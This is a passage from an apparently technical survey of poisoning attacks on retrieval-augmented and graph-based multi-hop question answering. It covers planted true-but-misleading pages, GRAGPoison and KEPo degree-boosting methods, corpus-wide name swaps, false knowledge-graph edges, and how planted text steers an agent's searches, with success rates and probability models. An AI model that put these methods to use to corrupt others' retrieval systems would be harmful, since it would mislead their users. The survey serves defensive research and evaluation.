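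In *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted more strictly in a related experiment. Their attack plants two or three true documents that lead a model to apply a real rule where it doesn't hold. In one case, the model is asked which license covers most Android software. The planted documents correctly state that another license, GPLv2, governs Android's patches to the Linux kernel, and that the kernel is part of the Android platform. The model answers GPLv2, but the correct answer is Apache 2.0.

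Fan and colleagues attacked systems that search only once, but three of their four question sets were multi-hop: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They made 1,000 attempts per set, on questions that all three target models had answered correctly. They tested the documents on a separate model and finalized them before any target model read them. About 31% of attempts produced no usable documents, and these counted as failures.

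On average, the target models gave the attacker's chosen answer 47.1% of the time. On a separate sample of 240 attempts, the rate was 36.1% after the researchers excluded attacks that failed an independent audit of the documents and questions. Both figures measure targeted attacks, so the fair comparison is with Zhou and colleagues' 52.1%. On the same 4,000 attempts, a single PoisonedRAG passage, which can contain false statements, succeeded 67.3% of the time. Restricting the attacker to true statements therefore made the attack less successful, at least with one search.

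The models often had what they needed to avoid the mistake. When Fan and colleagues asked a model directly whether the rule applied, the model correctly judged that the rule did not apply in 76.2% of the cases where it had given the attacker's answer.

### The right answer to a neighboring question

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested search agents by adding pages instead of editing them. They took a question, changed one condition so that the answer changed, and wrote pages that answered the new question. One original question is how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and the answer is 123. For the neighboring question, about 2023, the answer is 108. A page giving 108 for 2023 is true, but an agent that ignores the year will repeat the wrong number. The researchers call this failure "lazy grounding."

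They wrote ten such records per question, all giving the same neighboring answer. To avoid contaminating the web, they simulated the attack. Each search fetched genuine results, mixed in the ten records, ranked everything by similarity to the query, and returned the top ten. The records could push genuine results off the list, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing evidence rather than misapplied evidence.

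The experiment tested three models in the same ReAct-style agent on 100 questions from each of four test sets. Each agent answered every question three times with the records and three times without them. XBench, GAIA and BrowseComp+ mostly require searching in several steps, while HLE consists of expert-level academic questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each agent lost when the records were present. A negative number is a gain.

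| Model | XBench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 17.3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.3 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 5.3 | −9.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The mean loss over all twelve pairs of model and test set was 5.9 points. The largest loss was 17.3 points, with Tongyi DeepResearch falling from 69.3% to 52.0% on XBench. Six of the losses are probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, five could be due to chance, and the twelfth pair showed a clear gain. Losses also differed sharply between models, and Gemini 3 Flash lost almost nothing on average.

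Zhang and colleagues examined that difference on XBench, using one run for each of 100 questions. Snippets of the added pages appeared in the search results of every run for both Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs, and Gemini in 2. Tongyi gave the neighboring answer on 27.0% of XBench questions and Gemini on 7.7%. Because the snippets already contained the neighboring answer, lack of exposure doesn't explain Gemini's lower rate. The comparison doesn't establish that opening the pages caused the errors, because the two models differ in many other ways, and a model that accepts near matches more readily may also be more likely to open the pages.

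Tongyi adopted the neighboring answer on 20.7% of the XBench questions it had answered correctly without the added pages, and on 41.3% of those it had answered incorrectly. Adoptions in the second group did not lower accuracy, because they replaced one wrong answer with another.

Most of these errors occur when the agent writes its final answer, but the records could also divert a search partway through. One question asks for a chemical's catalog number in PubChem, a public database, and the neighboring page gave a molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi noted that the figure looked like a weight, searched for a compound with that weight, and returned the catalog number of the wrong chemical. A count of targeted successes would miss this error because the answer was neither the correct one nor the one on the added page.

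True pages on related topics can also supply an intermediate fact that the model is missing. One BrowseComp+ question asks for the protagonist of a video game that a certain company adapted for an early console. Without the added pages, Gemini named the wrong character. One added page gave the game's title, *Venture*, and Gemini used it to find the protagonist, Winky. With the added pages, Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose from 43.0% to 52.3%.

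Some of the added pages may have been false, although the paper's framing suggests they were factual. Three people checked 40 of the rewritten questions and confirmed the new answer for 34 of them. All 40 new answers were wrong for the original questions, so the measure of adoption is still valid.

Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the agent to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to identify what each piece of evidence supports before using it. With GPT-5 mini on XBench, the share of neighboring answers dropped from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, compared with about 64% without those pages.

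## Breaking links in graph-based retrieval

In the attacks described so far, a model works out how entities are connected while it answers, using the passages a search has returned. Graph-based retrieval does much of this work in advance. When the system indexes its corpus, a language model reads every document and extracts the entities and the relations between them, which the system stores as the nodes and edges of a graph. A false link that enters the graph stays there for every later question.

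### From a question to a path

In a graph, the three hops of the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died become a path through four nodes:

Billy Giles —died in→ Belfast —part of→ Northern Ireland —currency→ pound sterling

The system finds the node for Billy Giles, who is named in the question, and follows its edges. The method is attractive for multi-hop questions mainly because the system never has to write a query containing the word "Belfast".

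Suppose the same graph also holds a true edge from the Republic of Ireland to the euro. An attacker then needs only one false edge, from Belfast to the Republic:

Billy Giles —died in→ Belfast —part of→ Republic of Ireland —currency→ euro

If the attacker can only add that edge, the graph holds two paths and the model must choose between them. If the attacker can alter the genuine edge from Belfast, only the path to the euro remains. Either way, the last edge on the path to the euro is true, as it was in the example where the bridge for the Cowboys was changed to the University of Tulsa.

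Most systems collect a neighborhood of the graph instead of following a single path. In Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search picks the entities whose descriptions best match the question and gathers the relations attached to them. It ranks relations between two picked entities first, and then favors entities with many edges. Global search relies on communities, which are clusters of closely linked nodes. A language model summarizes each community during indexing, and global search answers from the summaries that best fit the question.

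### Why a lone false passage often fades

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on about 300 multi-hop questions each in geography, medicine and cybersecurity. The attack succeeded 70% to 97% of the time against ordinary retrieval, 59% to 86% against GraphRAG and 57% to 76% against LightRAG, a lighter graph system.

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The extraction model may leave out the false claim or favor genuine text in the same chunk. If the claim is extracted, it usually creates a node with few edges, which ranks below well-connected nodes. Both reasons follow from how the system works, but they did not measure either separately.

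Later studies disagree about how much the graph protects against poisoning. *KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 78% without a graph to between 8% and 43% with one. *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such protection on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG succeeded on 73% of questions with ordinary retrieval and 80% with GraphRAG. *LogicPoison* counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the system would have given without the attack, so GraphRAG's higher rate may only mean that it was less accurate to begin with.

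### One false relation, several questions

Liang and colleagues then designed GRAGPoison, which falsifies relations that several questions share. Their example is Stuxnet, malware that they describe as using a technique called DLL injection. One user asks how to detect Stuxnet and another asks how to mitigate it. The path to each answer includes the edge from Stuxnet to DLL injection, so a false edge to a different technique can mislead both users.

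The attacker can add text but cannot see the corpus or the graph, so they use a language model to infer the likely hops of each target question. A greedy procedure picks the relation that the most questions share, removes those questions, and repeats until it has covered them all. For each chosen relation, the attacker plants passages claiming that another entity of the same type has replaced the genuine one. Other passages link the substitute to extra entities, and those entities to the entity in the question. These links raise the substitute's degree, which overcomes the ranking that suppresses isolated claims.

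When GRAGPoison used GPT-4o to write its passages, GraphRAG answered 76.1% of geography questions, 75.8% of medical questions and 96.4% of cybersecurity questions incorrectly. With PoisonedRAG, the rates were 59.3%, 58.9% and 86.4%. Each relation that GRAGPoison poisoned covered 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, but required several passages because the default was three versions of the false relation and five supporting entities. GRAGPoison still used 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 68%, but in its geography figures GRAGPoison used 68% as much text as PoisonedRAG (104.7 tokens against 154.2).

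Increasing the number of supporting links from zero to three raised the success rate by 40% to 60%, while adding more copies of the same text had little effect. The attacker knew the graph both in these ablations and in the test behind the paper's headline rate of 98%.

Liang and colleagues do not report how many target questions GraphRAG got wrong before the attack, so these untargeted scores may include ordinary errors. In a targeted version, GraphRAG gave the attacker's chosen answer on 73.8% to 95.0% of questions. It is unclear what PoisonedRAG's scores in this comparison measure, because they are identical in the targeted and untargeted tests.

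### Tying the lie to a true fact

KEPo, the attack from Chen and colleagues, also only adds text, but it uses a different method to keep the new nodes from being isolated in the graph. The attacker asks the system the target question and notes the answer. A language model then invents a history in which the true answer was once accepted but a later finding replaced it with the attacker's answer. Because the passage mentions the true fact, extraction should connect the new nodes to ones already in the graph.

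Chen and colleagues justify the design with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is after a text X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens. They argue that a history leading from the true fact to the false one is less surprising than the bare false claim and so fits the graph better. Part of that result is arithmetic, because in their derivation the history doubles the length of the text, and the exponent spreads the same improbability over twice as many tokens. The ablation is better evidence. With LightRAG's local search, removing the invented history lowered the attack's success rate on questions about stories from 63.3% to 36.6%.

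The table gives Chen and colleagues' results, averaged over three question sets (stories, medical guidelines and MuSiQue). Each figure is the share of questions on which the output supported the attacker's answer, counting only questions the system answered correctly before the attack.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no graph | 78.3% | 78.4% | 74.3% | 77.7% |
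| GraphRAG, local search | 31.5% | 52.1% | 48.6% | 63.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 8.3% | 18.7% | 9.2% | 27.1% |
| LightRAG, local search | 30.7% | 49.9% | 47.2% | 60.6% |
| LightRAG, global search | 22.9% | 36.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42.6% | 47.3% | 41.5% | 58.8% |

GRAGPoison does much worse here than in Liang and colleagues' own tests. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, allowed it one planted text per question, and ran it on a simplified version of GraphRAG with different questions. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

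Global search was harder to attack in both systems that offer it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to ranking, because a short planted text can hardly dominate a whole community, but their retrieval figures for LightRAG on the medical questions don't fit that explanation. The planted text reached the top ten results more often in global search (78.2%) than in local search (69.1%), yet the attack succeeded less often (42.5% against 57.4%). On those questions, the protection seems to come after retrieval, when the model compares the planted claim with everything else it has received.

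### Swapping names throughout the corpus

LogicPoison assumes an attacker who can rewrite existing documents, and it adds no text. The attacker replaces names with others of the same type, such as one person with another or one date with another. The swaps form a ring within each type, and the attacker applies them to every mention in the corpus. Some of the names are the most frequent 5% of each type, which probably have the most edges in the system's graph. The others are names that a language model picks out as essential to the target questions.

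Xiao and colleagues used 500 questions from each of three datasets and several generators. GFM-RAG, one of the graph systems they tested, ranks results with a neural network pretrained on other graphs. HippoRAG 2 spreads relevance outward from nodes that match the question and uses a language model to discard irrelevant relations. The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that a language model judged not to match the correct ones, with PoisonedRAG's figure in parentheses.

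| Dataset | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | GFM-RAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.6% (72.8%) | 92.2% (80.0%) | 78.0% (70.4%) | 66.2% (66.0%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 91.6% (83.4%) | 95.6% (77.4%) | 76.0% (56.6%) | 71.8% (70.4%) |
| MuSiQue | 99.2% (77.8%) | 97.0% (77.6%) | 93.4% (74.8%) | 88.0% (68.0%) |

The paper gives no error rates for the unpoisoned systems. A very weak attack on 2WikiMultiHopQA that plants only a copy of the question gives a rough idea of those rates, with 15.6% wrong answers from GraphRAG and 10.0% from GFM-RAG. MuSiQue is harder, so more of its wrong answers may be unrelated to the attack.

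Xiao and colleagues say that the swaps destroy the graph's structure and cut paths at their bridges, but this is doubtful because swapping every mention of a name only relabels the graph. If the names Belfast and Dublin are swapped throughout the corpus, Billy Giles dies in Dublin, but Dublin is in Northern Ireland. The path still ends at the pound sterling, unless the model's memory of where Dublin is interferes.

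A swap breaks the path when it affects a name in the question or the answer, because the question and the expected answer stay the same. If Billy Giles trades places with another man, the search starts with facts about the wrong man. If 1890 trades places with another year, the corpus no longer gives the right answer to the Cowboys question. The procedure for choosing question-specific names takes them from the question's wording and discards any phrase absent from the corpus, so it probably misses most bridge entities that the question doesn't name. The attack also worked about as well without a graph, which suggests that it mainly corrupts the text rather than the graph's structure.

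In ablations on 2WikiMultiHopQA, Xiao and colleagues found that each group of names was effective alone and that the two together worked best. Swapping only the frequent names requires neither the target questions nor a language model. It would also garble answers to many unrelated questions, making the attack easier to notice despite its fluent sentences.

Much smaller edits may be enough for an attacker who can study the database. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that rewriting selected passages to control particular answers succeeded more than 93% of the time. A second attack fragments the graph by altering the wording that shows when two mentions refer to the same thing. It cut accuracy from 95% to 50% while changing less than 0.05% of the corpus.

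### False edges in a ready-made graph

Some systems search an existing graph, such as the fact database Freebase, instead of building one from text. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted false edges directly into such graphs. Their attacker does not know the right answer but can read the graph and add up to 20 edges per question, using only entities and relations already in it.

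GPT-4 first proposes five plausible wrong answers, and another model predicts which relations the system will follow. The attacker follows genuine edges up to the last hop and attaches a wrong answer there. If the graph has no such path, the attacker also adds a false earlier edge through a randomly chosen entity. In one example, a single false edge between Manchester and England causes a system to answer that the film *Manchester by the Sea*, which is set in Massachusetts, was shot in the United Kingdom.

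The most vulnerable of four systems was RoG, which plans a sequence of relations and then looks for matching paths. On WebQSP, a set of one- and two-hop questions, its exact-match score fell from 45.8% to 8.9%. Adding random edges lowered it only to 40.9%. Exact match is a harsh measure here because nearly half of these questions have several right answers, and one extra wrong answer counts as a failure. The share of questions for which RoG gave at least one right answer fell less, from 85.9% to 75.6%. Exact match also fell less for GCR, in which a general-purpose model chooses among answers that a specialized model proposes, from 44.3% to 34.5%.

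Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in retrieval. The systems retrieved at least one false edge for over 90% of attacked questions, but the models did not use all the false information they received. When SubgraphRAG, which retrieves a set of separately scored edges, retrieved a wrong answer for a question from CWQ, a harder set, it included a wrong answer in its output only about half the time.

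The retrieval figure for RoG is partly due to the setup, because the attacker predicted relations with the same model that RoG uses to plan. SubgraphRAG does not use that model and still retrieved false edges for most questions, so the finding does not depend on this overlap. The models were also not a reliable safeguard. When Zhao and colleagues gave six models the same poisoned results from RoG, F1 fell by 36% to 46% relative to the clean score. RoG's own specialized model, which was the most accurate without the attack, had the largest drop.

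### What each attacker can change

The scores above come from attackers with very different powers.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAGPoison | Adds text | Target questions | Any wrong answer, in the main test |
| KEPo | Adds text | Target questions and the system's answers | The attacker's chosen answer |
| LogicPoison | Rewrites names across the corpus | The corpus and target questions | Correct answer missing |
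| False edges | Adds edges to the graph | The graph and target questions | Lower accuracy, or planted answers in the output |

Anyone who can publish a web page that the system will crawl can attempt the first two attacks. LogicPoison needs write access to nearly every document, which suits an insider or someone who tampers with a copy of the corpus before indexing. Adding edges is realistic for a graph open to public editing, such as Wikidata. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) assumes an attacker with even deeper access, who edits the summaries and scores stored in a finished index. Because LogicPoison requires rewriting the corpus, its 97% success rate does not make it a greater practical danger than KEPo, which reaches 63%. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers have tested each graph attack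 on different systems, with different definitions of success.

### What a graph absorbs and what it spreads

A graph can merge repeated claims into one edge, which removes the advantage PoisonedRAG gains by repeating a false claim. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that extra copies added little, although they attribute it to the first copies already being in the graph. Merging also attaches a false edge to the real entity's node, where any question about that entity can reach it.

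The results for global search suggest that community summaries dilute a small planted claim. They protect less well once they contain the claim, because the model then reads it in the system's own summary, mixed with genuine facts. Ranking by degree has a similar drawback. It lowers the rank of an isolated false node, but it raises that rank if an attacker can add a few supporting links.

A false edge does the most damage when many questions depend on it. If an edge falsely places Belfast in the Republic of Ireland, the system could give wrong answers about the currency, government or head of state of the birthplace or workplace of anyone born or working in the city. GRAGPoison reports 2.3 to 3.4 questions per relation, but only within sets of about 300 questions. In a live system, the number would depend on how many users' questions rely on the poisoned edge.

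## How a wrong intermediate answer reaches the final answer

A false bridge corrupts one lookup, but the user usually sees only the final answer. A short probability formula helps separate the reasons the error does or doesn't reach that answer.

### Four conditions for a changed answer

Take a single planted passage claiming that the 1971 Cowboys played for the University of Tulsa, and a system that would have answered 1890 without it. The answer changes only if four conditions hold in turn:

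P(changed answer) = q × a × (1 − r) × d

Here q is the chance that the retriever returns the planted passage at the hop it targets, and a is the chance that the model then adopts the false bridge. If it does, r is the chance that the system recovers before answering, for instance because a later result leads it back to the right college, and d is the chance that a surviving wrong bridge gives a different answer from the right one.

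With invented values of 0.9 for q, 0.6 for a, 0.2 for r and 0.9 for d, the result is 0.39. A passage that the retriever returns nine times out of ten would change about four in ten of the answers that the system otherwise gets right. If the system's clean accuracy is 60%, the passage turns about 23% of all answers from right to wrong. Cutting adoption from 0.6 to 0.3 would halve the 0.39, and so would raising recovery from 0.2 to 0.6.

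If the attacker wants the specific answer 1894, the system must also find Tulsa's founding year and report it correctly, so d becomes the chance that the false bridge leads to that answer. If the system adopts Tulsa and then fails to find a date, the answer has changed, but the targeted attack has failed.

The term d matters because a wrong intermediate answer can still lead to the right final answer. A false link to the University of Oklahoma still gives the correct founding year, 1890. In the Billy Giles question, a planted passage that places Belfast in Scotland leaves the answer unchanged because people there also use the pound sterling. Wrong bridges probably go unnoticed more often in questions about currencies, countries or yes-or-no facts than in questions about dates or names, because many entities share the same value. An attacker can check beforehand whether a wrong entity would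 change the final answer and choose one for which d is close to 1, but has less choice if restricted to the entities already on a page.

### One weak hop or a whole sequence

Longer chains can help or hinder an attacker, depending on whether each extra step is another opportunity or another requirement.

Suppose the attacker has planted something at each of k hops, wants any wrong bridge, and succeeds at each hop with probability p. The chance that at least one hop goes wrong is

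1 − (1 − p)^k

Zhou and colleagues use this formula to argue that multi-hop systems amplify errors. For example, p = 0.3 over three hops gives a risk of about 0.66, more than twice the risk at one hop. This holds only if the attacker has an attempt at all three hops. Their attack can edit several neighboring pages or only the page at the weakest hop. In the second case, the risk is p for that hop, however long the chain is. All their questions had three hops, so their experiments don't test how the risk grows with length.

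Now suppose the attacker needs every step of an m-step sequence to work, and each works with probability s. The chance of success is

s^m

When an attack needs every step to succeed, each added step makes it less likely to work. If each of four steps has a 0.8 probability of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.41. The formula for a single poisoned bridge multiplies probabilities in this way because its four conditions must all hold. The same calculation applies when one planted page must send an agent to a second page, which the agent must then open, accept and repeat in its answer.

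### When multiplying goes wrong

Both of these formulas assume that success at one step is independent of success at another, which is often false. Suppose half of the questions are vulnerable with probability 0.6 at every hop and the other half are not vulnerable at all. The average per hop is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one error over three hops is 0.47, not 0.66, because the attacker's extra attempts on the second half always fail. Zhou and colleagues' results show this kind of unevenness. Their attack succeeded much more often when the decoy's role resembled the correct entity's.

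When an attack needs every step to succeed, the attacker benefits if some agents trust planted pages more readily than others. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of completing four independent steps is 0.41. That chance rises toward 0.8 if an agent that trusts the first planted page also tends to trust the next three.

The probability of completing a reasoning chain is exactly the product of its steps' success probabilities if each one is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this product for ordinary chains, with no attacker, in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*. They count a step as a success only if its result is correct and follows from the previous result. They need to assume a minimum success rate shared by every step only to turn the product into a simple bound.

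The four terms for a poisoned bridge are conditional in the same way, so their product is exact in principle. It can be wrong when researchers measure the terms separately, on different questions, and multiply the averages. Suppose a system adopts false bridges 90% of the time for obscure entities and never recovers from them, while for famous entities it adopts them 30% of the time and recovers from 40% of those it adopts. If the two kinds of entity are equally common, the averages are 0.6 for adoption and 0.2 for recovery, so the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The true share of questions on which a false bridge survives is 0.54, because the system adopts false bridges mostly for the entities where it never recovers.

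In Zhou and colleagues' retrieval test, the attack succeeded on 83.3% of questions when a simple lookup supplied the edited pages. They also recorded what share of those pages stayed in a real retriever's results. If the two figures were independent, their product should match the success rate measured with the real retriever.

| Pages returned per search | Edited pages still in the results | Product with 83.3% | Measured success |
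|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 78% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 81% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 82% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 82% | 81.9% |

The product is about right when the retriever returns ten pages and about ten points too high when it returns one. The share of edited pages still in the results may treat as missing only the pages that the edits pushed out. If so, pages the retriever would have missed anyway could explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, estimating q from ranking figures alone would have overstated this attack's effect.

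### 120 wrong chains and 91 changed answers

In the same study, when the lookup returned edited pages, GPT-5.1 searched for an entity outside the correct chain on 120 of 144 questions, and its final answer changed on 91. It had answered all 144 correctly with the unedited pages, so ordinary errors should account for few of the changes.

Dividing 91 by 120 gives 76%, which looks like an estimate of (1 − r) × d. However, that estimate requires all 91 changed answers to come from the 120 runs with a wrong search. Zhou and colleagues measured changed answers separately and don't report the overlap. Some changed answers may have come from runs without a wrong search, because an agent can take a wrong entity from an edited page and answer immediately, without searching for it.

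The totals still limit the possible overlap. Of the 144 questions, at least 120 + 91 − 144 = 67 and at most 91 had both a wrong chain and a changed answer. So between 56% and 76% of the 120 wrong chains ended in a changed answer, and between 29 and 53 of them still ended in the benchmark's answer.

At least 24% of the wrong chains did not change the answer, which tempers the paper's description of a cascade in which later hops are unlikely to correct an early error and tend to build a consistent chain around the wrong entity. It is unclear from the counts whether the agent recovered or the wrong entity happened to give the same result, and both are plausible. Some of the benchmark's questions ask for the country of a stock exchange, so an agent that picks Nasdaq instead of the New York Stock Exchange would still answer the United States.

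The relevant success rate is 63.2% (91 of 144) for someone who reads only the answer. The 83.3% rate matters more to someone who also relies on the intermediate steps, such as an analyst who copies a parent company's name from the agent's notes.

### Right answers without the right bridge

The final answer can also stay correct because the system never depended on the bridge. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) tested this by splitting HotpotQA questions into their two hops and asking each hop separately. It tested three of the best systems of the time on 1,000 of these examples, which people had checked and corrected. Each question came with ten paragraphs, so the test involved no search.

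In one example, the question asks for the year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. One system answered 1999 but named *True Lies* when asked for the film. Tang and colleagues suggest that it found the year by matching the band's name to nearby words.

The paper's first measure counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which penalized harmless differences such as "City of Angels" for "City of Angels (film)". A second, looser measure accepts most partial matches. The table covers only the multi-hop questions that each system answered correctly, and the percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

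| System | Missed at least one sub-question, exact match | Missed at least one sub-question, looser match | Missed only the bridge, looser match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4% | 48.9% | 23.1% |
| DecompRC | 50.4% | 38.4% | 22.3% |
| CogQA | 49.8% | 38.9% | 24.7% |

The last column is the most relevant to poisoning. Each system failed to name the bridge in nearly a quarter of its correct answers, yet still got the second hop right. This share is a rough upper estimate of how often the bridge did not matter to the answer, because a system might have used the bridge in the full question and then failed a sub-question phrased differently from its training data.

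These systems are long out of date, and a pipeline that searches for each hop in turn can't skip the bridge as easily, because it needs a name for its next query. Modern language models can also skip the bridge by recalling the answer from training.

Li, Yan and Käfer (2026), in *RASER*, measured how often this happens on 200 questions from MuSiQue. They replaced the correct answer in the retrieved passages with a plausible wrong one and asked each model again after a single search. GPT-OSS-120B gave the substituted answer on 41% of questions and the correct answer on 38%. The corresponding figures were 52% and 21% for Gemma 3 31B, and 67% and 9% for Llama 3 8B. In the remaining cases the models declined to answer or gave a different one.

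The share that followed the edit directly measures adoption, the term a, with retrieval guaranteed. But Li and colleagues edited the final answer, not a bridge, and they changed it wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages. The models therefore saw no genuine passage that contradicted the edit, whereas a planted passage usually has to compete with one. The difference between the models also suggests that one value of a won't fit every system, even for the same passages.

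### How errors accumulate without an attacker

Studies of ordinary mistakes show how strongly a final answer depends on the steps before it. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a human-checked test of 967 four-step questions with an answer for every step. One question asks which political party was founded *n* years before 1968 in the country of citizenship of the playwright who wrote *Candida*, where *n* is the number of different three-member committees that seven people can form. The four answers are George Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael, which was founded in 1933. The models answered from memory, with no retrieved passages and no planted text.

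When models answered all four sub-questions correctly but had to answer the full question without reasoning first, they got it right only about 60% of the time, on average across models. Letting them reason step by step raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 percentage points. The gain shrank as models missed more sub-questions, and when they missed three, reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

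A false bridge also leaves the model without a correct fact, so this result gives some reason to doubt that more reasoning alone would correct it. The evidence is indirect, though, because questions on which a model misses three steps out of four are probably harder in every way. A model that has just read a false version of a fact also differs from one that doesn't know the fact, and may have the true version in the same set of results.

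Gu and colleagues also tested how much errors in earlier steps affect later ones. They gave each step either the correct answers to the earlier steps or the model's own answers, including wrong ones. The fourth step failed 28.3% of the time with the correct answers and 33.0% with the model's own, so inherited errors added 4.7 percentage points.

GPT-5.4, answering without reasoning first, missed 13% to 15% of the sub-questions at each of the first three steps. The fourth step succeeds about 72% of the time when its inputs are correct. As a rough calculation, if that step relied on only one earlier answer, that answer was wrong 13% of the time, and every such error made the step fail, inherited errors would add about 9 percentage points to its failure rate.

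Two explanations fit the smaller figure. Early mistakes may cluster on questions where the model would have missed the last step anyway, which is another failure of independence. Some mistakes may also have been harmless, because Gu and colleagues scored the steps as multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that counts 34 committees instead of 35 will look for a party founded in 1934, and the correct option, Fine Gael, is still the closest of the four. On an open question answered from search results, the model couldn't recover by picking the closest option.

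The fourth step was also the hardest when the models had the correct earlier answers, so last-step failures in these questions mostly reflect the difficulty of the step itself. A poisoning study that attributed all of them to an earlier planted passage would overcount the failures caused by poisoning.

### What a system keeps after each hop

Recovery (r) depends a good deal on how a system is built, particularly on whether, when it writes the final answer, it still has the evidence that could expose a wrong intermediate answer.

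*HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang et al., 2026) describes a system that splits a question into sub-questions and searches a graph of facts extracted from the corpus. After each hop, a language model decides whether the results answer the sub-question. If they do, the system writes the answer into the next query and starts the next search from facts connected to it. This improves accuracy on ordinary questions. When the researchers stopped the system from carrying the bridge entity forward, accuracy on 1,000 MuSiQue questions fell from 71.6% to 64.5%.

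The same mechanism carries errors. In a four-hop example with no attacker, the correct chain was

California → Samuel Brannan → Sacramento → Rio Linda

and the system followed

California → Francis J. Banfield → New York City → New Jersey

The error occurred at the second hop, where the system accepted a plausible person whom the evidence did not support. It then searched for the wrong man and gathered evidence that fitted him. The later steps were consistent with one another and with the mistake, but they no longer fitted the original question. A planted passage naming Banfield outright would probably have been even harder to reject, because the language model would have had text that directly supported him.

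HyperProve follows the graph and also runs a fresh search at each hop. Without the fresh searches, its accuracy on four-hop questions falls from 49.4% to 34.3%. These searches can help the system recover from a bad neighborhood of the graph, but they are less likely to correct a wrong name, because the query already contains that name. After adopting Tulsa, for example, the system would search for the founding date of the University of Tulsa.

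The final step makes recovery even harder. If the system has marked every sub-question as answered, the language model writes the final answer from the original question and the sub-answers, without the passages. In the Cowboys case, its input would state that the team's college was the University of Tulsa and that Tulsa was founded in 1894. Even if the first search had returned the genuine team page, the model would not have it at this step, so it could catch the error only from its own memory.

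If any sub-question remains unanswered, HyperProve instead gives the model the original question, ten passages and the relevant facts from all the searches. This happened on 12.3% of the MuSiQue questions, and on 26.5% of those with four hops. A planted passage with a false intermediate answer is unlikely to trigger this fallback, because it makes the sub-question look answered. Nguyen Phu and colleagues warn that answers carried forward from earlier steps can misdirect the search, but they don't measure how often this happens.

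RASER keeps more evidence but gives the model a reason to disregard it. The system searches once and drafts an answer, then a small classifier that doesn't use a language model predicts whether more searching is worthwhile. In one of the options for searching further, a language model proposes up to two bridge entities from the passages, and the system searches again for each. A rule then drops a bridge entity if fewer than 5% of the passages from its search are new, or if fewer than 5% of the new passages mention it.

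The rule checks whether the corpus contains passages about the bridge, so a wrong bridge can easily pass. A search for the University of Tulsa would return plenty of new passages that mention it. An invented college would fail unless the attacker had also planted pages about it, so attackers can pass the test more easily by using real entities.

RASER then gives the model the surviving bridges together with passages from both the original and the later searches. Unlike in HyperProve's usual final step, the model may therefore still see the genuine page about the Cowboys. But the prompt presents the bridges as established and includes an instruction to treat them as authoritative. If one of them came from a planted passage, the model is being instructed to prefer it to any genuine page that contradicts it. The instruction makes sense for ordinary questions, where the proposed bridge is usually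 a useful hint and a small model might otherwise ignore it. Li and colleagues did not test the prompt without that instruction or with a false bridge, so the instruction's effect on recovery is unknown.

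## Planted passages that choose the agent's next search

A system that accepts a false bridge uses it in the next query, so whoever planted the bridge partly decides what the system searches for. In the attacks described so far, this influence was a side effect of changing an answer. An attacker can also make it the goal by using one planted passage to lead a search agent to others that the user's question would never have retrieved.

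### How retrieved text becomes the next query

A search agent's next query depends on everything in its working memory, including any planted text. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a deep research agent whose memory also holds the current plan and any intermediate notes. A planted passage can therefore influence every later query, even if the final answer never mentions it.

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, looked for traces of this loop in 14.44 million search requests. Outside agents had sent them to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research, between June and December 2025. For each pair of consecutive queries in a session, the researchers took the words that the later query added and checked how many had appeared in earlier results:

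traceable share = (new words that appear in earlier results) / (all new words)

The share averaged 54%. It was 78% when the agent narrowed its query and 70% when it moved to another aspect of the same topic, but 21% when it more or less repeated the query.

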